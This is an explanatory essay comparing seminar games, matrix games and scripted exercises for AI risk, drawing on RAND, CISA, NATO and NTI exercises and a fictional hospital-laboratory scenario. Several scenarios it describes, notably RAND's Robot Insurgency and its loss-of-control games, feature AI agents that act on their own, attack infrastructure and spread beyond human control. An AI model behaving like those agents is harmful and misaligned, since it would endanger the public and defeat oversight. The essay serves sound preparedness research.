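# Seminar games, matrix games and free play in AI risk exercises that span several domains

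## What the formats are and how they differ from a scripted exercise

In an AI risk exercise, officials, company staff and technical specialists meet for a few hours or a few days to work out how they would respond to a hypothetical harm involving an AI system. Designers have borrowed the formats for these exercises from emergency management and military wargaming. The most familiar format is the scripted exercise, in which the designers write the events beforehand and the events happen regardless of what the participants decide.

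Three other formats fix less in advance than a scripted exercise does. A seminar game is a facilitated discussion in which participants, often playing roles, decide how to respond to a given situation. In a matrix game, a player states an action and its intended effect, others argue for and against it, and its chance of success depends on those arguments. In free play, teams with their own goals choose their actions, and later events follow from those choices.

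### Why several fields share one exercise

Researchers mostly assess AI risks one domain, or field of specialist knowledge, at a time. One team tests whether a model helps an attacker break into computers, another tests whether it helps with dangerous biology, and power companies look after their own equipment. This division makes sense for testing because few people can judge both a computer intrusion and a laboratory method. But a series of harmful events can involve several domains, and a team that examines one step has no particular reason to notice the next.

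Between June 2025 and April 2026, the US research organisation RAND ran seven two-hour games that followed a chain of this sort. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes the scenario, in which China exploited American grievances about AI through an information campaign and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack were hard to tell apart. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes a similar 2026 exercise for members and staff of two US House of Representatives committees. It combined simulated attacks on ports, freight rail and airports with AI-driven misinformation.

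However, a scenario can span several domains without players from each of them. RAND's players acted as government policymakers, and the players in the second exercise were legislators and their staff. If no player runs a railway, the designers have to supply the knowledge of railways.

NATO's annual cyber defence exercise comes closer to mixing participants from different fields. According to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026), Ireland's team of more than 90 people at Cyber Coalition 2026 included soldiers, the National Cyber Security Centre, the health service and 18 staff from the electricity company ESB, with lawyers on hand. But a lead planner told the newspaper that the exercise does not currently use AI. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026), a wargame about attacks on American infrastructure during a war abroad, also includes both emergency managers and private infrastructure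 operators, but it is not about AI either. Jamison's *Army Hosts AI Cyber Exercise With Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that an adversary in the US Army's AI exercise of April 2026 used AI to attack faster than humans could respond, but that the 14 invited executives all came from cybersecurity.

### A laboratory scenario

In a fictional region, the hospitals share one laboratory-records system. One weekday morning, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) disrupt it. Test results go missing or appear in the wrong patients' records. Within the hour, an alert about an outbreak of a dangerous infection spreads among clinicians and then online. The alert is false, but nobody in the region knows that yet. Hospitals start to clear beds and ask the regional power operator, which had planned a maintenance outage nearby that day, to guarantee their supply.

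Four specialists have to deal with this:

- The **cyber specialist** is responsible for the records system.
- The **public health specialist** decides whether to treat the outbreak as real.
- The **power specialist** runs the operator's control room.
- The **public communication specialist** must tell the region something by noon.

How the agents got into the system does not matter here, since the exercise begins with the consequences.

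The decisions are difficult because they interact. The cyber specialist wants to take the records system offline to contain the disruption, but that would also remove the records the public health specialist hopes to use to check the alert. The power specialist can postpone the maintenance only by running worn equipment for longer, and some of the control-room staff have read the alert and would rather stay at home. If the communication specialist denies the outbreak before anyone has checked it, the denial may be wrong, but the alert will keep spreading if the specialist waits. Each of the four could make a choice that colleagues in the same field would approve, and the combined result could still be very bad for the region.

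### Injects, control teams and adjudication

An inject is a prepared piece of information that participants receive during an exercise, such as a call from a worried hospital director. In *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US doctrine for emergency exercises, control staff deliver injects and speak for people and organisations that are not taking part. The control team is the wider group that runs the game, answers questions and plays any actor that no participant plays. The UK's *Wargaming Handbook* gives the team's size as anywhere from one person to hundreds.

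Adjudication means deciding what a participant's action achieves. For example, if the cyber specialist takes the records system offline, the adjudicator decides whether the disruption stops or the agents have already reached another system. The adjudicator may be a person, a panel, a rulebook or an AI system. Adjudication is rigid when fixed rules determine the result, free when the adjudicator's judgement alone does, and semi-rigid when there are rules that the adjudicator may adjust. Some authors call free adjudication "open" or "loose", as in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*.

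The common names of exercises don't reliably indicate their format. A "seminar" in American doctrine is usually a set of presentations with little interaction, which is nearly the opposite of a seminar game. "Tabletop exercise" covers at least two designs. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes a basic version in which a facilitator presents a scenario that stays constant while the group works through a list of problems. In the more advanced version, prepared messages change the scenario during the discussion. "Free play" is also ambiguous. Guy Selway's *Different Wargames for Different Purposes*, a set of slides from the UK's defence wargaming school, distinguishes free play from rigid games by the amount of rules and data. A game could have few rules and still give no team a goal of its own.

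### Three questions that sort the formats

It is safer to identify an exercise's format by who writes the events, who may propose actions and who decides the results than by its label.

| Format | Who writes the events | Who may propose actions | Who decides results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted exercise | The designers, before the day | Participants, in answer to prepared messages and questions | The designers, in advance: the next event arrives regardless |
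| Seminar game | The designers set the situation, and the facilitator may update it | Anyone at the table, often in a role | The facilitator or control team, usually after discussion |
| Matrix game | The designers set the opening, and players' actions supply the rest | Each player, who states an action and its intended effect | The arguments for and against set the odds |
| Free play | The teams, through their choices | Each team, in pursuit of its own goals | An adjudicator, under rigid, semi-rigid or free adjudication |

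Organisers often depart from these usual arrangements, because the answer to one question does not fix the answers to the others. FEMA's advanced tabletop combines fixed events with free discussion. The designers write every message in advance, and the players may propose whatever they like in reply. In the traditional map-based wargame, or Kriegspiel, by contrast, Selway describes opposing factions confronting each other under a set of rules, so the players choose the moves and a rulebook limits what those moves achieve. FEMA also notes that in games generally the consequences of players' actions can be "either pre-scripted or decided dynamically".

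Control over information is another separate choice. *Highlighted Game Frameworks*, from George Mason University's Schar Strategic Gaming Project, includes a design in which the organisers isolate the teams and strictly control what each one learns, but the players still make the decisions.

Cyber Coalition 2026 was partly scripted and partly free play. NATO and national planners prepared broad "storylines", which each country adapted to its own infrastructure. A red team, meaning specialists who play the attacker, then tried to break into the defenders' simulated networks. The attackers and defenders chose their own moves, and the results apparently came from their contest on those networks. A map showed which countries had lost their virtual power grid, and one of the two Irish teams went red on it for ten or fifteen minutes before recovering.

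An exercise can combine free adjudication with fixed events, but a ruling then changes what happens next only where the designers have allowed for it. For example, an adjudicator may rule that the cyber specialist has stopped the disruption, but if the next scripted message assumes that the disruption continues, the ruling has no effect.

A request for a "more open" joint exercise is ambiguous. It might mean that participants can talk freely, that they can act freely, or that their actions change what happens next. A sponsor who pays for the last of these could easily get an exercise that only allows free discussion.

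### The scripted exercise as a baseline

Large scripted exercises follow a Master Scenario Events List, which *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* defines as a timeline of scripted events and expected player actions. Each entry lists a number, scenario time, sender, recipient, message, expected response and the exercise objective it serves. In the doctrine, this list is meant for exercises in which people carry out tasks in real time. A discussion can be run with just a facilitator, a few timed messages and a page of questions.

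In a scripted version of the laboratory scenario, the cyber specialist might learn at 09:00 that test results have gone missing, and the designers would expect them to call public health. At 09:40 the outbreak alert appears, and the designers expect the public health specialist to start checking it and the communication specialist to draft a holding statement. At 10:30 the hospitals ask the power operator to guarantee supply. After each message the facilitator asks the group questions, such as who has the authority to take the records system offline and whom that person must tell first. If the cyber specialist forgets to call public health, the control team can send an extra message, which the doctrine calls a contingency inject, to give the players a second chance to do what the designers expected.

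This design is very good for rehearsal, because people who will have to work together in an emergency practise the calls, forms and approvals in the order they would need them. It is also good for coverage, because every entry serves a stated objective and a planner can read down the list to check that each procedure is included. In an open discussion, a group absorbed in the records system may never get to the power operator.

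The third strength is comparison. Players in a wargame make different choices even from the same starting position, and chance adds variation, so the *Wargaming Handbook* treats wargames as impossible to reproduce. With fixed injects, two regions can receive the same alert at the same minute, and an evaluator can compare how long each takes to check it. This argument rests on how the format is designed and assumes that the two facilitators behave alike, but it seems right within those limits. Selway likewise expects rigid games to yield comparative, detailed outputs and freer games to yield broad, qualitative ones.

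Professional tabletop organisers also tend to prefer measurable results. Hurley, in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, cites a white paper that advises organisers to set success criteria beforehand, with measures such as response time. Brian Donohue, a security researcher whom Hurley interviewed, complained that exercises without a clear plan end up as "infosec Dungeons and Dragons", with nothing measurable to show. Designers of open formats have to answer that complaint, because sponsors will want to know what the exercise achieved.

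### An early AI case

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour exercise for more than 50 AI experts from government and industry at a Microsoft site in Virginia. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies, led the event. Participants worked through how their organisations would share information and respond together to a simulated cyber incident in an AI-enabled system.

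Designers of a discussion on this scale can borrow the expected response from the events list and write the answer they hope to hear beside each question. With 50 people and four hours, a facilitator needs such a guide to judge when a question has had enough time and whether the group has missed something the organisers need. But the designers have then decided in advance what a good discussion would produce, and the guide won't help the facilitator notice if the group arrives at a different and better answer.

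Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* quotes Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who said that participants in the Virginia exercise had speculated about new kinds of AI-enabled attack and that the exercise had helped to identify possible threats. This is some evidence that a prepared scenario does not prevent new ideas, but it is one participant's impression, and Axios gives no example of a threat that the group was the first to spot. Clayton Romans of CISA described a more modest benefit that is easier to believe. He said that the agency learned whom to contact at the companies when an AI incident happens, and that the companies learned whom to contact in government.

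The exercise was a weak test of cooperation between domains. The participants CISA named were technology and security companies, law enforcement, intelligence and defence bodies, and the Department of Justice. They included no hospital, health department or power company.

The follow-up partly addressed this. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* records a second exercise, in which AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft playbook for cooperating on AI security incidents. CISA later credited about 150 specialists across the two exercises with shaping the finished playbook. Drafting the procedures after one group had discussed them, then testing the draft with a second group, was a sensible use of tabletop exercises. CISA also posted the scenario of the first exercise, whose details it had initially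 kept private, so other organisations can now run it.

Organizers should probably revise a 2024 script before reusing it. The AI system was the target in 2024, but in the Army's exercise two years later AI carried out the attacks, faster than human defenders could respond. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, told reporters during Cyber Coalition 2026 that the time between an attacker finding a weakness and exploiting it could once be years, and might now shrink to hours or even minutes. Scripted exercises give every event on their list a time, so designers have to guess how fast events will unfold. Selway observes that rigid games require designers to be confident in their understanding of the subject. Their understanding of AI goes out of date quickly, and a fixed list gives participants few ways to correct it during the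 exercise.

### Where the script runs out

FEMA writes that controllers use the events list to keep participants' activity "within predefined boundaries". This is useful in a rehearsal, but it is a drawback when the organisers hope to learn about an unscripted route, which is a path from an AI capability to harm, or to a response, that the designers did not write into the exercise. The *Wargaming Handbook* warns of the same problem in training wargames, where too many predetermined events constrain the players' decisions and stop the story from developing.

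In the laboratory example, the public health specialist bypasses the records system at 09:45 by telephoning the laboratory and asking staff to read the morning's results directly from their instruments. They find nothing unusual, so the group has disproved the alert by a method the designers had not considered. The next inject still arrives at 10:30, and in it hospitals are clearing beds for an outbreak that everyone at the table knows to be false. The facilitator can ask the group to play along or announce that the laboratory's telephones were out of order. The power specialist then gets the rehearsal planned in the list, but the group's best idea of the morning is only recorded in the notes.

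## Seminar games: experts discuss a set situation

A seminar game needs only a room, a facilitator and a prepared situation, so it can look like a meeting. opanalytics.ca's *Characteristics of a Seminar War Game* treats the format as a blend of a seminar and a war game. Like a seminar, it has a small group, very little lecturing and a leader who questions the participants without dominating them. The group typically has about a dozen people, because in a larger one some may feel they have little chance to contribute. Like a war game, it has a scenario, a clock and sometimes a map, which distinguishes it from the many ordinary seminars that have none of these.

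The scenario and the clock are especially useful when people come from different fields. In a meeting about AI risk, staff from a hospital, a health department and a power company can each describe their own preparations, agree that coordination is important and leave. In a seminar game, the same people hear that it is 10:00, that the hospitals want an answer, and that the group has forty minutes to recommend something. If someone says "we would coordinate with our partners", the facilitator will probably ask which partner they would call first and what they would ask for.

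### How a Day After AGI exercise runs

The main example in AI policy is RAND's series of Day After AGI exercises, which run on its Infinite Potential platform. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. RAND had already used the "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation when it ran a version about information warfare six times between January and June 1995. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, each run let the organisers refine their ideas before the next.

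*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the current procedure in detail. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. In this scenario they play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Each player represents the interests and responsibilities of a post, such as Treasury Secretary, but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has convened the meeting, and so has a natural reason to interrupt and press for an answer.

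A subject expert briefs the players on the crisis and can clarify the events if they ask. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the briefing mentions a change, players assume that politics, technology and the weaknesses of computer systems are roughly as they are today, so they don't have to argue about the future. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should want, what it could do and what might follow. Players also consider courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up. They end the turn by making a recommendation to the president.

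In the second turn, the expert returns with news, usually bad, and the group repeats the same steps. Afterwards, the facilitator asks the players to reassess their first response. Some sessions add backcasting, in which players start from the crisis and work backwards to identify what anyone could have done beforehand to prevent it or limit the damage.

A dedicated notetaker records the whole discussion under three headings:

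- key issues, meaning the judgements on which players' decisions depended
- capabilities that players wished they had
- playbooks, or plans that someone should have written before the crisis

### One turn of the laboratory scenario

The four specialists in the laboratory scenario could play a turn like this in forty minutes. The facilitator plays the head of the regional emergency committee, who must give the governor a recommendation at 10:40. An expert briefly describes the missing results, the outbreak alert and the hospitals' request for guaranteed power. The public health specialist asks whether the alert came from the records system, and the expert replies that nobody knows yet.

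The cyber specialist wants to take the system offline at once, but the public health specialist wants to check the alert in it first. The facilitator asks how long the check would take. The answer is two hours, which the cyber specialist considers far too long. So far, each specialist has defended a position that colleagues in the same field would recognise.

Then the power specialist mentions that some control-room staff have read the alert and want to go home. The communication specialist had been drafting a statement for the general public and had not thought about the control room. If those staff leave, the hospitals may lose the supply they are asking for, so the first message has to go to the control room. The group needed both specialists to connect the false medical alert with a possible power failure.

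The public health specialist suggests phoning the laboratory, an idea that conflicted with the next inject in the scripted version. In the seminar game, the facilitator can spend ten minutes on it, and asks who has the laboratory's direct number and who is allowed to order the records system offline in the meantime. Nobody is sure about either. At 10:40 the group recommends keeping the system running for one more hour while someone makes the call, postponing the maintenance until the evening, and telling control-room staff that officials are checking the alert.

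The notetaker now has an unresolved issue (who may order the system offline), an information need (which hospitals cannot manage without guaranteed power) and a missing plan (how to reach the laboratory when the records system fails). But the group has not learned whether an hour's delay would let the agents do more damage. The facilitator could give an opinion, or say "assume that it works" and move on.

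### Robot Insurgency: a second turn that is already written

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has disrupted vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. One week later in the scenario, investigators determine that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and have begun to take over factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

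Players are free in what they discuss and recommend, but the events are as fixed as in a scripted exercise, so the second turn is the same whatever they decide in the first. A group that recommended isolating suspicious data centres and a group that prepared for a confrontation with China would both be told that the agents had spread.

Since every group faces the same two problems, analysts can compare their responses. The comparison is only approximate, because RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. Players never experience the results of their first decision, so when the facilitator asks them to reassess it, they can say they would have acted differently, but without having seen it fail. Teams need another format if their choices are to shape later events. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025)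 describes a separate game about rivalry between states over AGI.

#### From notes to findings

After the four runs, RAND analysts who had observed the sessions compared notes and picked out the issues, capabilities and playbooks. They included both needs that players stated and needs that the discussion only implied, so a reader can't always tell a player's request from an analyst's inference. Smith and colleagues do often record how many groups raised a point. All four groups wanted a way to shut down selected machines, and two discussed how the public would react. Only one pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so the government would need another way to talk to its partners, a point that a single session could easily have missed.

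The most prominent finding concerns attribution, or identifying who carried out the attack. Players regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. Against a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. Because a government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, players wanted a much faster way to establish who was responsible. They also looked for steps that would make sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

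The designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and listed attribution among that turn's questions, so it would be misleading to treat the prominence of attribution as a discovery. It is more informative that the participants preferred such incompatible responses.

Players also wanted the government to be able to examine an unfamiliar AI model quickly to learn what it could do, who owned it, and whether the attack was deliberate or an accident. They were unsure who should do this. Many noted that most people with the right skills work for private companies, and some suggested a rapid partnership with AI developers. The government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks to tell it how the agents were behaving.

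Finally, players wanted a response plan written in advance for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. All four groups doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown, so they asked which systems to switch off first. They did not know which infrastructure was most exposed, and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors.

At that point an engineer from a water or power company would have been very useful, but Smith and colleagues mention nobody from a utility. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere, whom RAND chose for their knowledge of AI, AI policy and national security. RAND also invited serving officials from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence community. An engineer would have given the players someone to ask, though one might not have been enough,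 since research on group discussion suggests that groups often neglect what only one member knows.

### Exercises that join AI to other fields

RAND has used the same method for a scenario about AI and biology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether governments should restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They also had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress.

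Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, a public health measure that would also help in a natural outbreak. A group that discussed only AI models might well have ranked something else first, but the exercise included no such group for comparison.

The seven Societal Warfare games, in which China exploits American anger about AI, had a more mixed set of players. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* lists former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. Besides the trouble with attribution, the players found that state and local officials might face such a campaign first and have to respond without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved. That seems plausible, but the list includes no state or local officials, who would know best which arrangements already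 exist.

RAND's synthesis on loss of control combined 26 games that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026. Two of the five scenarios dealt with energy, one in Europe (European Energy) and one on the Korean peninsula, and the other three were called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. A need that recurs in such different scenarios is less likely to come from the details of one of them, but a synthesis this broad can leave out the particular decision that gave rise to the need.

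*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* gives some of that detail for one of the five scenarios, drawing on six sessions in 2025. A Chinese AI system starts to repair the weaknesses that American intelligence had used to watch Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers disruption just before a typhoon. Many players favoured aggressive countermeasures, including sabotage of the Chinese system, even though they lacked reliable intelligence about what it could do and never settled who had launched the attacks. Their willingness to escalate is weak evidence of how officials would behave in a real crisis, because the events were written in advance and China could not retaliate for what a player had just proposed.

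#### Officials in three European countries

RAND Europe ran seminar games with governments, together with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

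In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, with few safety constraints. The government's influence over the first developer is now of little use. This is a good use of a prewritten turn because a group that had solved the problem neatly by pressuring one company had to think again about a model that no company could withdraw.

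The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds beforehand. They had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and wanted independent technical capacity to check it. The American players in Robot Insurgency had asked for something similar. The two groups were in different countries and played different scenarios, but both wanted governments to understand AI systems for themselves. Both exercises used the same method, which may have encouraged the similar answers.

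#### Specialists in Munich

The exercise with the best mix of specialists came from outside RAND. In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, and the Munich Security Conference brought together 14 senior people from AI, biotechnology, international security and public health. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes three prewritten moves covering 13 fictional months. An unusual outbreak begins in an invented country, investigators trace it to an extremist group that had used AI tools to engineer the virus, and by the third move more than 60 million people have died.

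In that move, the participants played members of an international commission of inquiry. They considered several ways to prevent misuse of the AI tools and judged each by how effective and feasible it was and how likely it was to hold back useful science. They then recommended adopting, rejecting or further exploring each one. The discussion therefore produced a definite result, which many seminar games do not.

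Participants most favored managed access, which requires users to show that they are legitimate before they can use powerful tools. They also liked financial and regulatory incentives. They thought built-in screening was valuable but technically immature, and they disagreed sharply about punishment. Controls on the data that developers use to train the tools received the least support. The group also wanted an international forum on these risks because it thought existing bodies were too slow and lacked technical expertise.

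Severance and colleagues separate these findings from their own recommendations, which they say do not necessarily reflect the participants' views. Other organisers should do the same, because readers can otherwise mistake the host's policy proposals for the conclusions of the invited experts.

Even so, the choice of guests can affect the findings. Several participants in Munich cited the DNA synthesis industry as a model of self-regulation, and two of the 14 worked for Twist Bioscience, which is part of that industry. Severance and colleagues do not say who made the point. The two may simply have known the most about the industry, but an organiser should also want to hear from someone who regulates it.

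### Why RAND keeps the games short

RAND's exercise gives participants only two hours to discuss a crisis that involves power, water, foreign policy and an unfamiliar AI. Smith and colleagues explain that RAND chose a light format so that it could repeat the exercise with varied groups. Because nobody knows how AGI would affect the world, the designers wanted people with different experience to look at the same problem. Busy officials are also more likely to give up two hours than two days.

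The format can be repeated many times. By autumn 2025, Rich Girven of the RAND team had counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now refers to hundreds of simulations.

Adding up the totals in RAND's various reports would be a mistake, because the same session could appear in two reports and look like independent support for a finding. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also covers 26 games, from April 2025 to May 2026, and one of its two scenarios, Business and Civil Society, is also in the loss-of-control synthesis. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games from October 2025 to February 2026, which may overlap with the European Energy sessions.

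Repeating a game also produces many notes. For the economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to summarise them, and people then checked the summary for accuracy and completeness. This is a sensible way to find common themes, but a summary of 26 sessions could easily omit a remark that one specialist made once. Organisers who hope to find unscripted routes should have someone read the original notes.

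### What the discussion leaves untested

Seminar games are good at showing what people need to know before they can decide. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six sessions of a game in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI and an American company then claims to have already achieved it. Players' recommendations depended on whether they believed such claims, how they defined AGI, and whether they thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. A government could start working on those questions now.

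The evidence that plans are missing is a little weaker. If players cannot name a plan, either none exists or the players have not heard of it. In one Robot Insurgency session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, who might well not know what plans a government department has. Organisers can easily ask the department afterwards whether a plan exists.

The evidence is weakest on whether a proposed action would work. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to counterattack the rogue agents, with ideas ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Nobody in the exercise determined whether any of this would stop the agents, or what such weapons would do to the infrastructure that players also wanted to protect. The report rightly lists a counterattack as a capability that players asked for, and readers should not treat it as a tested recommendation.

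Expert ratings do not remove the problem, as the Munich exercise shows. Participants gave data controls low marks for feasibility, mainly because so much biological data is already public. But Severance and colleagues define the measure as applying to data that is not yet public or that researchers will generate in future, and they note that the group hardly discussed such data. The participants had largely rejected a different proposal from the one they were given. A facilitator could have caught this by rereading the definition aloud, or by asking one participant to argue for the measure before the group rated it.

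RAND plans future runs of Robot Insurgency in which players may receive the rapid attribution that earlier groups asked for, or play a version in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. They may also get a finished playbook to criticise. If groups with rapid attribution make clearer decisions than earlier groups did, that would be some evidence that the capability is worth having. It would not show that anyone can build it, or that the shutdown in the playbook would stop the agents.

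## Matrix games: arguments settle what happens

In RAND's Robot Insurgency game, players could recommend a counterattack on the rogue agents without learning whether it worked. In a matrix game, the group has to settle whether an action succeeds before the next player acts, usually by turning the arguments into odds and rolling dice. The result becomes part of the story, and players can rely on it in later arguments.

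### Where the format came from

Chris Engle, a clinical social worker at Indiana University, invented the matrix game in 1988. ShadowBox Training's *Matrix Games* describes his aim as wargaming with words rather than numbers. According to *Kazhdyy Gorod*, an introductory matrix game about unrest in a fictional post-Soviet city, Engle found existing wargames too complicated and thought they missed the point. He wanted to let players bring in anything they considered relevant, including culture and beliefs, and play anyone from a single person to a whole country.

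One of the first people to run matrix games in Britain described the games' early years in a 2016 post on the blog Wargaming Miscellany. Engle published his first article on the idea in May 1988 in *The Nugget*, which circulated among members of a British wargaming society. By his second article, in July, two players gave opposing accounts of how an event would turn out and argued about which was better. A referee decided if they could not agree quickly.

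The "matrix" in Engle's games was originally a set of cue words, printed on cards, that helped players build arguments. The cards for a pirate game, for example, included "lunge", "wound" and "anger". In 1991 two British enthusiasts twice ran a game about the Peninsular War with a pack of 54 cards, and found that players stopped needing the cards after a couple of turns. Engle, in *Free Engle Matrix Games*, now uses "matrix" for the scenario itself, meaning the maps, characters and central problem that suggest to players what might happen. The name is unrelated to the payoff matrices of game theory, which are tables of what each player gains or loses from every combination of choices.

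Once the cards were gone, an argument still needed an action, a result and three reasons. One player opened a game by arguing "I win!", and the argument failed because he had no reasons to offer.

### How a turn works

Tom Mouat, a British officer, has run matrix games since 1988. Mouat (2020), in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games*, recommends a procedure with these steps:

1. A player states one action and the measurable effect it should have.
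2. The player gives reasons why it would happen.
3. The other players give any reasons why it might not.
4. The facilitator weighs the reasons, merging weak ones and striking out repeats.
5. If nobody has a good objection, the action succeeds. Otherwise the facilitator or the group sets the odds, and someone rolls dice.
6. The result becomes an "established fact", which holds until a later argument changes it.

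The last step is the main difference from RAND's seminar games, in which the designers wrote the second turn in advance. In a matrix game, players can cite an earlier success as a reason in later arguments, and anyone who dislikes that success must use an action to reverse it.

Each player gets only one action per turn. Mouat defends this limit because having to choose reveals what players consider most important, and everything else their organisation does counts as business as usual. The action can be large, such as mobilising a militia, but players can't combine two actions into one. *Matrix Game SWOT Analysis*, a one-page list of the format's strengths and weaknesses, warns that some players find the limit very hard to accept.

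A player also cannot use an argument to change another player's mind. If the power specialist in the laboratory scenario wants the communication specialist to address the control room first, the two have to negotiate in a corner of the room between turns, because a dice roll cannot produce that agreement. Mouat advises organisers of analytical games to record what each side offered in these conversations and why they agreed or failed to agree.

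At the end of a turn, the facilitator reviews the new facts and asks what they would lead to together. Mouat suggests giving one experienced person the job of arguing for unintended consequences. This would suit the laboratory scenario well, because each specialist there can make a sensible choice that causes trouble for the other three.

Players can represent things other than people and organisations, and Mouat's examples include an earthquake. A designer could therefore have one player represent the AI agents, working from a short brief on how they tend to behave, so that the agents can respond to what the specialists do. However, the agents would be only as inventive and realistic as the person playing them.

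Mouat recommends at least six turns, which leaves time for two rounds of action, reaction and counter-action. At up to half an hour per turn, a game lasts three to four hours. In *Use Matrix Games in Training*, Domaingue, who designed games about conflict for the US State Department, suggests six to eight players in teams of two, each playing one actor. With four teams, each action in a half-hour turn gets seven or eight minutes. If the dozen people in a typical seminar game all acted separately, each action would get two and a half minutes, which is hardly enough to hear three reasons and an objection. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* also criticizes settling results through discussion because it takes up every participant's time as well as the referees'.

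### Two dice and the records system

After the seminar game, the four specialists were still unsure what the AI agents would do while the records system stayed on. In a matrix game, the cyber specialist could act on that worry at 10:00 by taking the system offline until the evening. The intended effect is that no more test results go missing or appear in the wrong patients' records while hospitals work on paper.

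The cyber specialist gives three reasons this would succeed. One regional team controls the system and can disconnect every hospital at once. Hospitals already work on paper during planned maintenance. And nobody has seen the agents do anything outside the records system.

The public health specialist objects that the group would lose the records it needs to check the outbreak alert. This is a good reason not to take the action, but it doesn't make the action more likely to fail, so the facilitator leaves it out of the odds and notes it as a consequence. The power specialist then says that control-room staff who are told to disconnect something during a fault sometimes keep one link open because they need it, and that a busy emergency department might do the same. The facilitator accepts this objection, which makes three reasons for and one against, a net two in favour.

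In a common version of the rules, the player rolls two six-sided dice and needs a total of 7 or more. Each strong argument in favour adds one to the roll and each strong argument against subtracts one. If the arguments are evenly balanced, the action has a 58% chance of success, because 21 of the 36 possible rolls total at least 7. The cyber specialist adds two to the roll and so needs only 5 or more on the dice. Of the 36 possible rolls, 30 meet that target, which gives an 83% chance.

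| Net strong arguments | Total needed on two dice | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Two against | 9 or more | 28% |
| One against | 8 or more | 42% |
| Balanced | 7 or more | 58% |
| One in favour | 6 or more | 72% |
| Two in favour | 5 or more | 83% |
| Three in favour | 4 or more | 92% |

The starting chance of success is deliberately above 50%, so that most actions succeed and the game keeps moving. Mouat calls this a "narrative bias". The first net argument in favour adds 14 percentage points, the second 11 and the third 8, so each additional argument helps less.

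Suppose the dice show a two and a four. The total of 6 is enough, although it would have failed if the arguments had been balanced. It is now an established fact that the records system is offline and the hospitals are working on paper. In the next turn, the public health specialist can no longer propose to check the alert in the records and has to find another way, such as telephoning the laboratory. Whoever plays the AI agents can argue that hospitals would take longer to disprove a second false alert because they are working on paper.

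If the dice had shown a one and a two, the action would have failed, and the power specialist's objection would have explained why: one emergency department kept its link open, and the agents went on altering results there. Mouat considers this useful because the group doesn't have to invent a reason for the failure afterwards. Facilitators can also treat very high or very low totals as unusually good or bad results.

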